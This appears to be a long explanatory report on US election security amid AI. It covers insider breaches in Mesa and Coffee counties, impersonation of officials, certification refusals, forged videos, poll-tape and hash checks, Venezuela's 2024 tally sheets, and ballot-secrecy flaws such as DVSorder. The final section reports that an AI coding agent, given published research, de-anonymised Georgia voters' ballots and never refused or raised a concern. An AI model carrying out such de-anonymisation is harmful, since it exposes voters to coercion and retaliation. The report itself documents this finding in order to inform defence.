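A common defence against impostors is the call-back, in which the person who receives a request hangs up and rings the supposed sender on a number already on file. This probably would not have helped Romero, because a call to the clerk's office would have reached Peters or somebody she had lied to. The county's personnel records would also have supported her story, because her deputy had filed the paperwork. A useful check had to reach someone who did not depend on Peters for the answer.

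Call-backs work much better against deception by an outsider with no accomplice, which AI makes easy. Software can imitate a state official's voice or write a convincing email from an equipment vendor, but a clerk who rings the real official will learn that the official never called. Two other rules can also help staff who don't recognise a fake. The first requires two people to approve any unusual request, so an impostor has to fool both. The second is a written list of things staff never do because of a call or a message, such as giving out a password or moving ballots.

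The Brennan Center also passes on inexpensive advice to use a password manager, require a second proof of identity at every login, and regularly train staff to resist phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files. Training is probably the least reliable of the three against AI, because staff can no longer count on clumsy wording to reveal a fake message.

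The harm from deceiving an official depends on what that official can hand over alone. A stolen password may let an attacker into the office's computers, and from there into the unofficial results or the voting software. Hand-marked ballots and a proper audit are already designed for that possibility. If the ballots are in a locked room that takes two people to open, deceiving one of them does not give an attacker access to the ballots. Officials should therefore be most suspicious of requests about the ballots or the audit, and should confirm them in person and in writing.

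### Insiders in Coffee County

When Halderman replied to MITRE that outsiders had already had repeated access to Georgia's voting equipment, he was referring to Coffee County, a rural county in the south of the state. *What the Heck Happened in Coffee County, Georgia?* (Bower, 2023) reconstructs the events from court records and surveillance video. On January 7, 2021, Cathy Latham, who chaired the county's Republican Party, led a computer forensics team into the elections office. Misty Hampton, who supervised the county's elections, and Eric Chaney, a member of its elections board, welcomed them.

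The team had come at the request of Sidney Powell, a lawyer working with President Trump's legal team, and spent several hours copying data. The copies included files from the election server, the voter check-in computers and ballot memory cards, according to Niesse in *Pro-Trump team copied Georgia election data, records show*. Outsiders got access at least three more times that month, and more than a dozen people in several states later obtained the copies. Scott Hall, a bail bondsman who went with the team, claimed in a recorded call that it had also scanned every ballot, which would mean outsiders handled the paper ballots as well as the computers.

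The elections board later said that it had not known of the visit or authorised it. Hampton testified that Chaney had told her to allow the copying, but one member could not decide for the board. Skoglund (2022), in an expert declaration for the *Curling* lawsuit, concluded that the people involved had created "an illusion of authorization". Chaney used his position on the board, Hampton cooperated, and several attorneys lent their professional standing. Other participants were simply credulous. An insider scheme can therefore also rely on deceived people, as it did in Mesa County. Staff need to know who has the power to approve a request and see the decision in writing, because asking whether someone in authority has approved it is not enough.

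Both groups of insiders took an interest in claims that the 2020 election was rigged. At a board meeting that November, Hampton warned that a dishonest administrator could change votes while resolving unclear marks, and said that "the honest person is not in every county". Bower points out that Georgia's statewide audit later that month would probably have caught such changes. But an audit can't catch an insider who only copies software, because copying doesn't change the count.

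### How the two breaches came to light

The safeguards meant to prevent or record unauthorised access revealed neither breach. In Mesa County, the cameras were off. A couple of months after the update, screenshots of a video showing the county's confidential passwords appeared online, and the state began to investigate.

Cameras recorded the breach in Coffee County, but the footage had no effect for more than a year. A state official was still denying the breach in April 2022, according to The Current's *Sleepy Coffee County wakes to national spotlight* (2022). The AJC reports that the documents confirming it came from a lawsuit by private citizens, not from Georgia's investigators. According to Lawfare, state investigators later interviewed only about 15 people and took most of their material from that lawsuit.

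These cases suggest that schemes with several participants tend to leak, but the evidence is biased because schemes that stayed secret can't be counted. A better safeguard than relying on leaks would be for someone outside the office, such as the state or observers from both parties, to review the door records and video on a fixed schedule. Peters could order the cameras off, but a reviewer would have found a gap of more than a week in the video.

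A jury convicted Peters on seven of ten charges, including three of trying to influence public servants through deceit. The judge sentenced her to six months in jail followed by more than eight years in prison. President Trump announced a pardon in December 2025, but the appeals court ruled in April 2026 that a president cannot pardon state crimes. The court upheld her convictions but ordered a new sentence because the trial judge had improperly considered her protected speech.

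The governor, Jared Polis, then shortened Tina Peters' sentence after the president pressured him to, and she left prison on June 1, according to *Colorado elections clerk released from prison after governor commutes sentence* (Riccardi, 2026). *Nothing in Tina Peters’ parole stops her from working in elections again* (Slevin, 2026) reports that her parole does not forbid election work and that a California elections office has shown interest in her.

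In Georgia, Powell and Hall pleaded guilty. The charges against Hampton and Latham ended in November 2025, when the prosecutor decided that pursuing them would not serve the state's interest, according to Georgia Recorder (2025). Prosecution probably deters some insiders, but less if they expect a powerful ally to help them afterwards.

Georgia still uses the software the visitors copied. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in August 2026 that the state had not updated it since buying the system in 2019, although the manufacturer had released several updates. The secretary of state's office had offered a $15 million patch, but nobody funded it. When the State Election Board considered forcing an update before the midterms, the office replied that counties were already building their ballots. There is no evidence that anyone has tampered with the machines, but an attacker who obtained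 a copy in 2021 has had more than five years to study software that has hardly changed.

### Officials under threat

A threatened official, unlike a deceived one, knows at once that something is wrong. Bomb threats and mailings of white powder disrupted election work in 2024, and federal agencies helped the states respond, according to CBS News. Threats against an individual can also continue for years. Freeman, a poll worker in Fulton County, faced harassment and intimidation after the 2020 election. The prosecutor who ended the Georgia case called her "a genuinely sympathetic figure", but said the defendants accused of harming her had not done so in Fulton County. A local prosecutor may have no case to bring when threats come from another county or country.

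Intimidation endangers an audit most when one person can decide how it runs. A frightened clerk might postpone the audit, stop it early, decline to order a full hand count or resign partway through. Observers can recognise a missed step only if the law says when it should happen. If the law fixes the audit's date and a published rule determines when it may stop, threatening the clerk achieves very little, because the clerk makes neither decision. The state also needs someone ready to take over if the clerk cannot continue.

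Local officials want help with this kind of planning. The Brennan Center's 2026 survey found that broad majorities support having the government provide security training, scenario exercises and help responding to incidents. The federal government used to provide these services.

### Pressure from above

A few months into President Trump's second term, political appointees at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked CISA, the cybersecurity agency that had confirmed the flaws in Georgia's equipment, to acquire a voting machine secretly and hack it. *Trump Appointees Asked a Federal Cybersecurity Agency* (Mannix and Clark, 2026) attributes this account to two former officials. The findings were to go to the White House, and the appointees told CISA not to warn the manufacturer about any flaws. CISA's staff repeatedly answered that the request was impossible, in part because the government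 had just laid off the people who could have done the work, and the appointees eventually stopped asking.

Testing a voting machine is a normal way to find weaknesses, and CISA had handled such findings before. The secrecy alarmed the staff, as did the instruction not to tell the manufacturer, since that would leave the flaws unfixed. One of the former officials feared that the White House could keep the findings "in their back pocket to invalidate" results it disliked. That is one person's interpretation of the motive, and the request led to nothing. But an official who wanted to reject a result could cite a flaw that only the government had known about, even if nobody had ever exploited it.

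In 2025, Kurt Olsen, the president's adviser on election security, tried to ban voting machines used in more than half of the states, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *Exclusive-Trump officials tried to ban half of U.S. voting machines*. He asked whether the Commerce Department could declare the machines' components a national security risk. Banning machines shortly before an election could make voting and counting harder across much of the country without anyone altering a ballot.

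At the same time, election offices could no longer turn to CISA for help. Route Fifty's *Trump’s cuts to federal cybersecurity agency CISA leave election officials worried* (2025) recounts that the agency was founded in 2018, during Trump's first term, and helped states strengthen their election security. Its staff assessed local offices for physical and digital risks and ran practice exercises with them. DHS froze this work early in 2025. According to ProPublica, every CISA employee who specialised in elections eventually lost their job or moved to another one. The agency also stopped funding the centre through which election offices shared warnings about threats. Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, compared the cuts to closing the national weather and ocean agency before hurricane season.

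A DHS spokesperson told ProPublica that CISA had strayed from its legal mission into "electioneering". Many Republicans regard the agency's earlier alerts to social media companies about false claims about voting as censorship. That complaint is about disinformation work and does not explain why CISA should stop checking election offices' locks and networks. In November 2025 a CISA official said its experts would still give election guidance if asked, according to OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025).

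Mannix and Clark report that some states no longer trusted the administration enough to share information with the agency. Parks (2026) reports that by June 2026 voting officials feared DHS itself might threaten the election. A clerk who gets an urgent call from a federal agency may therefore have to consider both whether the caller is an impostor and whether there is good reason to question a real official's request. Calling back establishes only whether the caller is genuine. To decide whether to comply, the clerk needs a lawyer and a written rule about which requests require a court order.

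Requiring two people to agree gives little protection if both answer to the same hostile superior. Protection then has to come from people the superior does not control, such as judges, state officials or members of the public who hold their own copies of the evidence. For example, they can use published local tally sheets to expose a central authority that announces false totals.

### Do thousands of separate offices protect an election?

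The United States has more than 8,000 election jurisdictions. Many people find this reassuring because they think an attacker would have to succeed in many offices with different staff, equipment and procedures to change a national result. Hicks made a version of this argument in 2016 when he said that hacking the system would take an army.

AI weakens the argument where each extra attempt consists of messages or calls. Suppose an attacker tries to deceive one official in each of 8,000 jurisdictions, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success each time. The attacker should expect about eight successes, and the chance of none is about 1 in 3,000. Few attackers could try on that scale when each attempt took a skilled person hours of work.

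Eight successes scattered at random would seldom fall where they could change the result of a close contest. In Georgia, one attempt in each of the 159 counties would have about a 15 percent chance of at least one success. But repeating the attempts would also take little effort, and ten tries in every county would raise that chance to about 80 percent if the tries were independent.

Decentralisation can also give defenders many chances to notice mass deception. If one in fifty of the 8,000 officials recognised the attempt and reported it, there would be 160 reports. A centre for sharing threats is needed to collect them and warn the other offices. Without one, each office may treat its own strange phone call as an isolated incident.

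Many election offices share software, so they are less separate than they look. Every county in Georgia uses the same system, and DouglasNow (2023) explains that copying the software from small Coffee County was therefore as useful as copying it from Fulton County. In 2021, all of Colorado's counties had contracts with the same supplier. An attacker who wants a copy of a state's software can choose the office with the most willing insider, so having more offices may even make the software easier to get.

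Paper ballots have to be altered in person. To reverse a lead of 12,000 votes, about the size of Biden's in Georgia in 2020, an attacker would have to swap more than 6,000 ballots. If each pair of corrupt workers could swap 100 without anyone noticing, the scheme would need more than 60 pairs, and all of them would have to keep quiet. AI might help an attacker find and approach these people, but every extra pair would be another possible leak. Spreading ballots across many offices is therefore still a strong protection in a large contest, but a town election may have only one pile of ballots and so lack this protection.

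### Duties that one person should not control

Officials can undo an audit even if the ballots are safe, because they decide whether to start it, whether to enlarge the sample and whether to certify the result. The first two decisions need little judgement. The law can fix the date of the audit, require every county to take part, and let a court or state official step in if a county does not. The risk limit already determines whether to enlarge the sample, and no official should be able to override it.

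Certification is harder because some local officials believe it gives them a vote on whether the election was fair. Even a small county's refusal to certify can be used to argue for federal intervention. In December 2020 the elections board of Coffee County, which had some 15,000 voters, refused to certify the machine recount because the total differed from the first count by 51 votes. Hampton had told state officials that she was not sure whether she had scanned one batch twice, and the state attributed the discrepancy to human error. A Trump campaign lawsuit cited the refusal, and so did draft executive orders that would have had federal departments seize voting machines, though Trump never signed them.

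Courts have not let officials refuse to certify elections. In 2022 all three commissioners of Otero County, New Mexico, refused to certify a primary, citing debunked theories about voting machines. The secretary of state sued, the state Supreme Court ordered the county to certify, and two of the commissioners complied (Rivas, 2026, *How rogue counties could help Trump and throw the midterms into chaos*). In Washoe County, Nevada, one commissioner has voted against certifying every election since 2020, including her own re-election, but her colleagues have outvoted her.

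None of these refusals overturned an election. They can still use up the time needed for recounts and court cases in a close contest, and they give people a reason to doubt a sound result.

After the November 2026 midterms, Republicans in six Colorado counties declined to certify the results (Hausmann, 2026, *Local Colorado officials won’t certify midterms, showing denialism’s hold on GOP*). Their refusal had no effect, because most members of the county boards had signed and the state had certified the results on November 27. The Republicans in Boulder County complained that the audit covered only "races won by wide margins" and that the board could not verify the chain of custody (Robinson, 2026, *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results*). One of them, David Brown, said he did not claim to have evidence of wrongdoing.

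The complaint is partly reasonable. Auditing a lopsided contest does not confirm the result of a close one, and a board that never sees the custody records has to trust someone else's account of them. But refusing to sign does not check any ballots. Auditing the close contests would answer the first objection, and a compliance audit that the board could inspect would answer much of the second.

Vickie Marquardt, one of the Otero commissioners, has a more basic objection. She says she would refuse again because it isn't right "to certify something you don't think is right". Nobody should have to swear to a statement they believe is false, and a rule that forced officials to sign whatever the machines reported would make certification worthless as evidence. But her standard depends on what she believes, and AI makes it easier to forge evidence or sustain pressure that can change an official's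 beliefs.

The law could reduce the conflict by changing what the signature means. Officials could certify facts that other people can check, namely that they completed the canvass, that the figures matched the records, and that the audit either confirmed the outcome or led to a full hand count. A member who finds a missing box of ballots should be able to put it on the record and take it to court the same day, and the law can allow that without giving any one member a veto.

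## Public evidence against forged videos, recordings and results

Adversaries can attack an election's outcome by trying to put the wrong candidate in office, or they can leave the ballots alone and attack belief by trying to convince people that the wrong candidate won. A forged video of workers destroying ballots can directly affect only belief, because the votes are still in their boxes and an audit would still confirm the winner.

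Unlike people who alter votes in secret, people who want to discredit a count need an audience, and they may find one even if officials do everything right. Disbelief can also lead to real interference, such as a county board refusing to certify the result or a sheriff taking the ballots away. People can spread disbelief without forging anything. Verified Voting's *Post-Election Audits News* includes the group's response to a July 2026 address in which, it said, President Trump made false and misleading claims about election security.

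### The liar's dividend

When forgeries are convincing, people can claim that a genuine recording that incriminates them is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this the "liar's dividend." If the security footage of the 2021 breach in Coffee County, Georgia, came out now, the people in it could say that AI had made it. Investigators would have to rely more on other evidence, such as testimony and the copied files.

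Forgery weakens genuine recordings as evidence. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that workers in a county destroyed ballots, and a 50 percent chance that a video of it would appear if they did. When good fakes were rare, such a video might have appeared in 1 in 1,000 counties where no ballots were destroyed. Seeing one would raise the viewer's estimate to about 1 in 3. If forgers can produce a video for 1 in 4 of those counties, the same footage should raise the estimate only to about 1 in 500.

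A viewer who distrusts video in general is hard to fool with a fake but also hard to convince with real footage of a crime. Other viewers will probably believe the videos that suit their side and dismiss the rest as forgeries.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the liar's dividend in survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely dismissed a real scandal as misinformation regained some support when people had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had watched a video of it. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available, so video may offer less protection against false denials now.

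### Bucks County, Pennsylvania

On October 24, 2024, a video spread online that appeared to show an election worker in Bucks County opening mail ballots and tearing up the ones for Donald Trump. According to Goldin, Catalini and Swenson (2024), members of the public reported it, and local election officials and police debunked it within three hours. The next day ODNI (2024), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, assessed in a joint statement with the FBI and CISA that Russian actors had "manufactured and amplified" the video.

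The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) noted that the forgers used envelopes of the wrong colour, and the county's election board said in a statement quoted by CyberScoop that the materials were "clearly not" its own. A forger with photographs of the real envelopes could now easily get the colour right, so officials should not expect such obvious mistakes next time.

Other parts of the rebuttal would have worked equally well against a flawless video. Pennsylvania law does not let counties open mail ballots before the morning of Election Day, so no worker should have been opening any in October. Ballot accounting would also show a shortfall if someone had destroyed ballots after staff logged them.

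A week later, on November 1, a second joint statement from ODNI (2024) blamed Russian influence actors for another fabricated video. The video showed people who said they were from Haiti and claimed to be voting illegally in several Georgia counties. If such a video gave names or addresses, a county could check the claim against its list of who had voted.

### False claims in the 2026 midterms

On November 3, 2026, the day of the midterm elections, a social media post claimed that the FBI had seized 20,000 fraudulent ballots in Houston, all marked for Democrats. Users shared it nearly 10,000 times. The FBI told a reporter that it had carried out no election-related searches. The photographs were also from elsewhere, showing a vehicle marked with the name of the FBI's Atlanta office and ballots from San Francisco. The rebuttal was public by November 6, when 央广网's *美中期选举传言频现 多条被证伪* (2026),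 a Chinese state media report, relayed it along with other American fact-checks.

Another post, on November 4, claimed that a man who had died 16 years earlier was still registered to vote near Houston. It showed a text message reminding him to vote and a page with his obituary. Fact-checkers searched the county's registration records and found a living voter in his forties with the same name. The reminder was meant for the living voter and had gone to the wrong phone. Even a perfect test for forged images would not have exposed the false claim, because the poster had drawn the wrong conclusion from genuine images.

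The fact-checking site Lead Stories found more old material with new captions. *Video Does NOT Prove 2026 Massive Voter Registration Fraud Scheme in Pennsylvania* (2026), published on November 5, traced a video of a supposed new fraud investigation to a 2024 press conference. *Maine Secretary of State NOT Caught With Box of 250 Ballots* (2026), published on November 10, reported that the missing box was from the 2025 election and had turned up in Maryland, not in the secretary of state's office.

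Some false claims involved no footage. One used a bar chart that compared votes for the US House in 2022 with projected totals for 2026, and presented the difference as 20 million unexplained Democratic votes. Lead Stories answered it on November 9 in *20 Million New Blue Votes Are NOT Confirmed* (2026). A change in turnout can produce such a difference without fraud.

AI was common elsewhere in the campaign. The Chinese report mentions more than 220 campaign-season videos made at least partly with AI, including an attack ad that attributed invented words to New York's governor and New York City's mayor. But none of the fact-checks above identified AI as the source of the false claim about voting or counting. They show that a false caption can still be enough to spread such a claim, but the sample is too small and unsystematic to show that AI forgeries of vote counting were rare.

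People can base such claims on honest mistakes by officials. An error in Milwaukee delayed the results of the August 2026 primary, and people alleged tampering. About a month later, Shur (2026) reported in *Milwaukee election audit logs show no evidence of fraud, experts say* that the logs showed a human error and nothing suspicious. This took much longer than the three hours in Bucks County, but it used records from the event itself. Logs are good evidence about an accident but weaker evidence against someone who controlled the computer that wrote them. Officials need the paper ballots to check for that kind of tampering.

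Lead Stories' *What We Know About Claims That Early Voters' Ballots Were Switched* (2026) covers vote-switching claims from states including Florida, Ohio and Texas. Officials can answer such a claim by showing people hand-marked ballots, but printouts from ballot-marking devices would not settle it.

### What rebuttals achieve

Research on fact-checking is somewhat encouraging. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood found that fact-checks made people in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom less likely to believe false claims, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. John Carey, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues tested messages about election fraud in the United States and Brazil. Confidence in elections rose when people learned beforehand how the safeguards worked, and when they heard corrections from sources they had reason to find credible.

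The researchers in these experiments showed participants the corrections, but outside an experiment, many people who see a false post never see the rebuttal. Correcting one claim may also do little for general trust if another arrives an hour later, and AI lets a forger produce false claims faster than a county can investigate them. So it makes sense for officials to explain the safeguards before the election and to publish evidence that addresses many possible claims at once.

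### Comparing the poll tapes

Election workers call the printout of a precinct scanner's totals a poll tape. Appel (2026), in *Publish the Poll Tapes*, proposes using these tapes to check everything that happens to the totals after they leave the scanner. The check has four steps:

1. **Witness.** Poll workers print the tape and sign it in front of party representatives and members of the public. In some places the parties' watchers sign too.
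2. **Copy.** Witnesses photograph the tape or write down its figures before anyone takes the results to the central office.
3. **Publish.** The county puts scans of all the signed tapes on its results website and keeps the originals.
4. **Compare.** Anyone can check each tape against the county's published figure for that precinct, then add up the precincts.

This catches a clerk's typing error, a memory drive altered on the way to the office, and a central computer that adds incorrectly. Appel considers transporting and adding up results more error-prone and less secure than the scanners. Antrim County's false election-night figures in 2020 were an error of this kind.

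Appel gives two other American examples. In one of Rush Holt's early campaigns for Congress, the county clerk's election-night report showed his opponent winning. Holt's volunteers had copied down the totals in almost every precinct, and found that the clerk's office had transcribed one precinct's total wrongly, by more than the margin of victory. In Shelby County, Tennessee, in 2015, a photograph of a posted tape showed 546 votes where the county had reported 330. That mismatch led to the discovery of 1,001 dropped votes.

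Comparing a scanner's printed tape with its memory drive can't reveal an error inside the scanner, because both get their totals from the same software. It also can't reveal whether somebody swapped ballots before they were scanned. Officials still need risk-limiting audits and secure ballot custody to address these problems.

Poll tapes, though, are printed within minutes of the polls closing, while an audit may be two weeks away. They also cover every contest on the ballot, whereas most risk-limiting audits cover only a few. If someone circulates a fake results page on election night, reporters can compare it with the tapes without having to work out who made it.

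The chance of catching an altered total depends heavily on how many polling places volunteers cover. Suppose a county has 200 polling places, volunteers photograph the tapes at 60 of them, and the county publishes none. Someone who alters the total of one randomly chosen precinct in the central computer has a 70 percent chance of picking one that no volunteer covered. Someone who alters ten at random has less than a 3 percent chance of avoiding all the volunteers. But an attacker could instead choose polling places where nobody was watching, and Appel notes that some counties lean so heavily towards one party that the other can't find enough volunteers.

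Official publication of the poll tapes would largely solve this, and some counties already do it, including Tarrant and Wichita in Texas. Independent witnesses are still useful, because otherwise a dishonest county could publish false tapes to match its false totals. In a later article in the series, Appel reports that any member of the public can witness the tapes in at least 30 states, but that some New Jersey county boards claim to bar the public from poll closings, contrary to state law. Puri (2026), in *SCRUTINEER volunteers take videos of poll tapes on election night*, called for volunteers to record publicly posted tapes in November 2026 where the law allowed it.

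Vote centres, where people from many precincts can vote, make it harder to compare tapes with published totals. If 410 people vote at their own precinct's polling place and 260 of their neighbours vote early at a centre across town, the precinct's published total may combine the two groups, in which case no single tape will match it. Counties could make this comparison much easier by publishing polling-place, early and mail votes separately.

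### A hash as a public commitment

Election data also comes in files too large to print on a tape, and anyone with access to a file can edit it without leaving a visible mark. Outsiders can detect such edits with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short code. The standard version, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single vote makes the code completely different.

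Officials can therefore publish the code first and the file later. The code reveals practically nothing about a large file's contents, but it commits officials to them. When the file comes out, anyone can run the calculation on an ordinary computer and check whether the codes match.

Georgia did this for the audit of its June 2026 primary runoff. The audit compared hand counts of 401 batches of ballots with the machine tallies, so observers needed to know that nobody had adjusted the tallies to fit the hand counts. At 3:58 p.m. on June 25, Gabriel Sterling posted the hash of the batch tally file on social media. A week later the Secretary of State released the file, which covers every batch in the state, and explained how to compare it with the post.

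To cheat, someone would have needed two different files with the same hash. Finding such a pair by trial and error takes about 2¹²⁸ (3.4 × 10³⁸) attempts, or roughly ten million years at a trillion trillion attempts a second. This assumes that SHA-256 has no weakness that allows a shortcut, which cryptographers have tested for more than twenty years but have not proved. Publishing a second hash from a differently designed function would be an easy precaution in case an AI system finds a shortcut.

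A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since the hash was published, but not that the tallies in it were correct. Officials must also commit to the tallies before anyone draws the random sample. Georgia's announcement gives the time of the post but not the time of the draw.

Relying on a social media post to preserve a commitment is also risky, because the platform could remove it, an intruder could take over the account, or a forger could circulate a fake screenshot with a different code. It would be safer to send the 64-character code at the same time to both parties, several newspapers and anyone else who wants it. A forger would then have to explain why the fake differed from so many independent copies.

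### Would signed labels on media help?

Provenance labels apply a similar idea to photographs and video. In the best-known system, Content Credentials, a camera or editing program attaches a digitally signed record of where a file came from and how it was edited. Only the holder of a secret key can make the signature, and it no longer matches if someone changes the file afterwards.

A valid label is good evidence that a particular device or organisation signed a particular file. In 2026, a label with the original date would have shown that the Pennsylvania press conference was old, and one with the original location could have shown that the "Houston" ballots were in San Francisco.

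Provenance labels would have helped much less in Bucks County if the forgers filmed a person tearing up props, because a camera can correctly certify that it recorded a staged scene. Labels also can't correct a false inference from a real document, like the one about the dead voter.

Missing labels are a bigger problem. Many cameras don't add them, and some websites remove them when users upload a file, so a genuine video will often have none. If the public learned to treat unlabelled footage as fake, the liar's dividend would grow. A poll worker who secretly filmed a crime might also have good reason to remove a label that could identify the camera.

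The most promising use is therefore a narrower one, in which election offices sign their own videos, notices and results so that people can check whether a supposed announcement came from the office. This would help against a fake recording of a clerk, as long as the public knew to expect a signature. A dishonest office could still sign false results, so signatures can't replace the poll tapes.

### Could someone forge the tally sheets?

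Image software can forge a photograph of a poll tape as easily as any other picture, by changing the figures, copying the signatures and adding a convincing crease. One anonymous photograph therefore proves little by itself.

Forgery is much harder when several people who distrust each other hold copies of a record. Suppose a poll worker and watchers from two rival parties all photograph the same results tape, and a fourth picture later appears with different figures. The forger can't change the three existing copies. Each witness can say which version they saw, and officials can produce the original paper, which most states require them to keep. If somebody has replaced that too, a court can order a count of the ballots.

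Copies of the tapes made before the county announces its totals are especially useful, because a forger doesn't yet know the official figures. False tapes would also have to match the number of voters at each polling place and everyone else's copies.

An attacker could still release thousands of fake tapes to confuse people. Volunteers could start with copies from witnesses whose names and polling places were recorded before the polls closed, since checking every picture for signs of editing would be hopeless. They could then ask for the original only where those copies disagreed with each other or with the official figure. They could largely ignore an anonymous picture that conflicted with three matching copies.

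### Venezuela, 2024

In Venezuela's presidential election of July 28, 2024, the opposition used this kind of evidence against a government that did not want to accept it. President Nicolás Maduro claimed to have won with 51.2 percent of the vote. According to Appel, opposition volunteers had collected copies of the tally sheets from 80 percent of the polling places, and the copies proved that Edmundo González had won 67 percent.

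The missing fifth of the polling places could not have made Maduro's claim true if they held about a fifth of the votes. González's 67 percent of the other four-fifths comes to 53.6 percent of all votes, so he would have had a majority even if he had received no votes in the missing places. Those places would have needed to hold more than a quarter of all votes to put his majority in doubt. With near-complete coverage, critics can't dismiss the result by saying that the opposition collected sheets mainly where it was popular.

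Several things made the copies credible. The voting machines had printed them at thousands of separate polling places, where party witnesses were entitled to copies. The printouts carried signatures and machine-printed codes. The opposition put them online so that journalists and researchers could add up the votes themselves. The authorities ran the machines and had no reason to make their own candidate lose.

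If the opposition had altered its copies of the records, the electoral council could have exposed the forgery by publishing its own results for each polling place and showing where they differed, but it never did. The council blamed a cyberattack for disrupting its work, officials called the opposition's documents forgeries, and prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into their publication. In August, Venezuela's supreme court, which was loyal to the government, declared Maduro the winner.

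The Carter Center, which had sent an observer mission, concluded that the election could not be considered democratic. A panel of United Nations experts examined a small sample of the published tally sheets and found that all had the security features of the originals. The panel also said that announcing a winner without detailed results had no precedent in contemporary democratic elections.

González had already fled to Spain when Maduro began a new term in January 2025. Maduro lost power a year later only because US forces captured him. No Venezuelan institution had acted on the tally sheets. The electoral council, the courts and the armed forces all stood by the government, so the people with proof of who had won could not get the result corrected.

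The tally sheets still denied Maduro the uncertainty that a missing record would have given him, and they gave other governments a reason to reject his claim. But evidence can change a result only if someone with the power to correct it is willing, or can be forced, to do so. When Holt's volunteers challenged the county clerk's report with similar evidence, officials reread the totals on every voting machine and confirmed that Holt was right.

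## Ballot secrecy and the publication of ballot data

The tally sheets in Venezuela were convincing because they gave a total for each polling place. Each total covered hundreds of voters, so it revealed little about how any one of them voted. Cast-vote records and ballot images show each ballot individually, and many election offices release them so that outsiders can recount the votes. More detailed data lets outsiders find more errors, but it also makes it easier to work out who cast which ballot.

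Officials have settled this conflict in opposite ways. *Privacy Violations in Election Results* (Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse, 2023) lists Alaska, Georgia and Maryland among the states that release individual ballot records, while officials in Indiana, Missouri and South Carolina have refused requests for them. The case for release is strong. Researchers used such records to show that a badly designed ballot had lost one candidate enough votes to change the winner of the 2000 presidential election. In Afghanistan in 2010, polling station managers manipulated their counts much less when they knew somebody would photograph and publish them.

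### Why secrecy protects the result

Vote buying and coercion depend on proof of how someone voted, so voters get no receipt. A published ballot can supply that proof, because a voter can deliberately mark it in a recognisable way and point to it later.

Published data can also expose people who never agreed to sell their votes. Marilyn Marks's advocacy group, the Coalition for Good Governance, warns in *GA lawsuit seeks to stop the spread of traceable ballot records* (2026) that an employer, a sheriff or an official who decides on benefits could act on knowledge of how someone voted without revealing its source. No audit would detect a bought or coerced vote, because it is correctly marked on the paper and even a perfect hand count would include it.

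### What ordinary results already reveal

Even a flawless voting system can reveal how some people voted. The names of people who voted are public in most states, so if all ten people who voted in person in a precinct chose the same presidential candidate, the published total reveals how each of them voted.

Unanimous votes are rare except in small groups. Suppose there are two candidates and each voter independently has a 70 percent chance of preferring the first. Five voters will all agree about 17 percent of the time, but 22 voters will all agree only about once in 2,500 elections.

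Kuriwaki and colleagues measured how often published election results reveal individual votes in Maricopa County, Arizona, where about 2.09 million people voted in 2020. Reporting only precinct totals would have revealed at least one vote for 19 people. The county actually reported mail and in-person votes separately, which exposed 1,088 people. Releasing every ballot record would have exposed 3,492, or 0.17 percent of voters. Of those, 86 percent had cast provisional ballots or special ballots limited to federal offices. The rate was two to five times higher in a later primary, when fewer people voted in each precinct.

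These numbers suggest that publication is fairly safe, but they depend on two exclusions. Kuriwaki and colleagues leave out both voters who choose to reveal their own ballots and any information in a record that shows when the voter cast the ballot.

### The DVSorder flaw

People cast their ballots in public view, so a file that shows the order of the ballots may be enough to link some of them to their voters. Scanners are therefore supposed to hide that order by giving each record a random label. In July 2022, researchers at the University of Michigan and Auburn University discovered that the labels from Dominion's polling-place scanners were not random enough, and that anyone could recover the order from published data. The flaw, which they called DVSorder, doesn't let anyone change a vote.

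*DVSorder* (Crimmins, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) describes how slowly election offices were warned about the flaw. Parts of 21 states used the Dominion scanners, and at least 11 states had vulnerable data online. Hundreds of local offices needed to know, but neither Dominion nor the federal agencies seemed ready to tell them privately. The researchers went public on October 14, 2022, less than four weeks before the midterm elections.

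Minnesota, where six counties used the scanners, responded the same day with the Secretary of State's *Office Statement on Additional Steps to Protect Ballot Privacy* (2022). The state later changed its law to let officials withhold records likely to connect votes with voters. California's state office did not pass the warning to San Francisco, which began publishing vulnerable records on election day. The city tried to remove the revealing labels in March 2024 but missed some places where they appeared.

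A fix was federally certified on March 16, 2023, as part of the same Dominion update that Georgia postponed and still has not installed. Michigan and several other states have installed the update.

Certification should have caught the flaw earlier. Researchers had found a similar one in 2004, in the first academic study of an electronic voting machine, and had found at least ten more since. The current federal standard, VVSG 2.0, forbids data that reveal the order of voting. But according to Crimmins and colleagues, the checklist laboratories use to test machines had no item for that rule as of 2024.

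### What Springer found

The Springer experiment mentioned at the start used records from Georgia's May 2026 primary. Springer, in *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot*, reports three results, which are easy to confuse:

- An AI coding agent recovered the casting order of 1.52 million ballots, or 98.9 percent of the in-person ballots in 114 of the 139 counties examined.
- About 1 percent of the early in-person voters were identifiable with certainty from public files alone.
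- With a further public record, the agent matched voters to ballots at two sites. In Heard County it tied most of the 650 early voters to a specific ballot and narrowed the rest to within a single swap. It did about as well with 1,860 early voters at a busy vote centre in Cherokee County.

The first number is much larger than the others because putting ballots in order does not by itself identify anyone. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that more than 2,200 of the roughly 2,500 people at the two sites were matched "with fair certainty." Springer thinks the same could be done in any affected county.

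The flaw had already been public for almost four years and was found without AI. Springer, who is not a security researcher, gave the agent the published research and spent a few hours and $20. Turning such a paper into working software would once have taken a trained programmer weeks or months, and Springer argues that this difficulty had in practice protected voters. Georgia's officials had also relied on it, mostly dismissing the flaw as too convoluted to exploit. The agent never refused the task or raised a concern.

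Jeanne Dufort, a county Democratic chair in Georgia with no technical training, says she did much the same with one rural county's records in a few hours. She has a stake in the matter because she is now suing over the records, but her account is consistent with Springer's.

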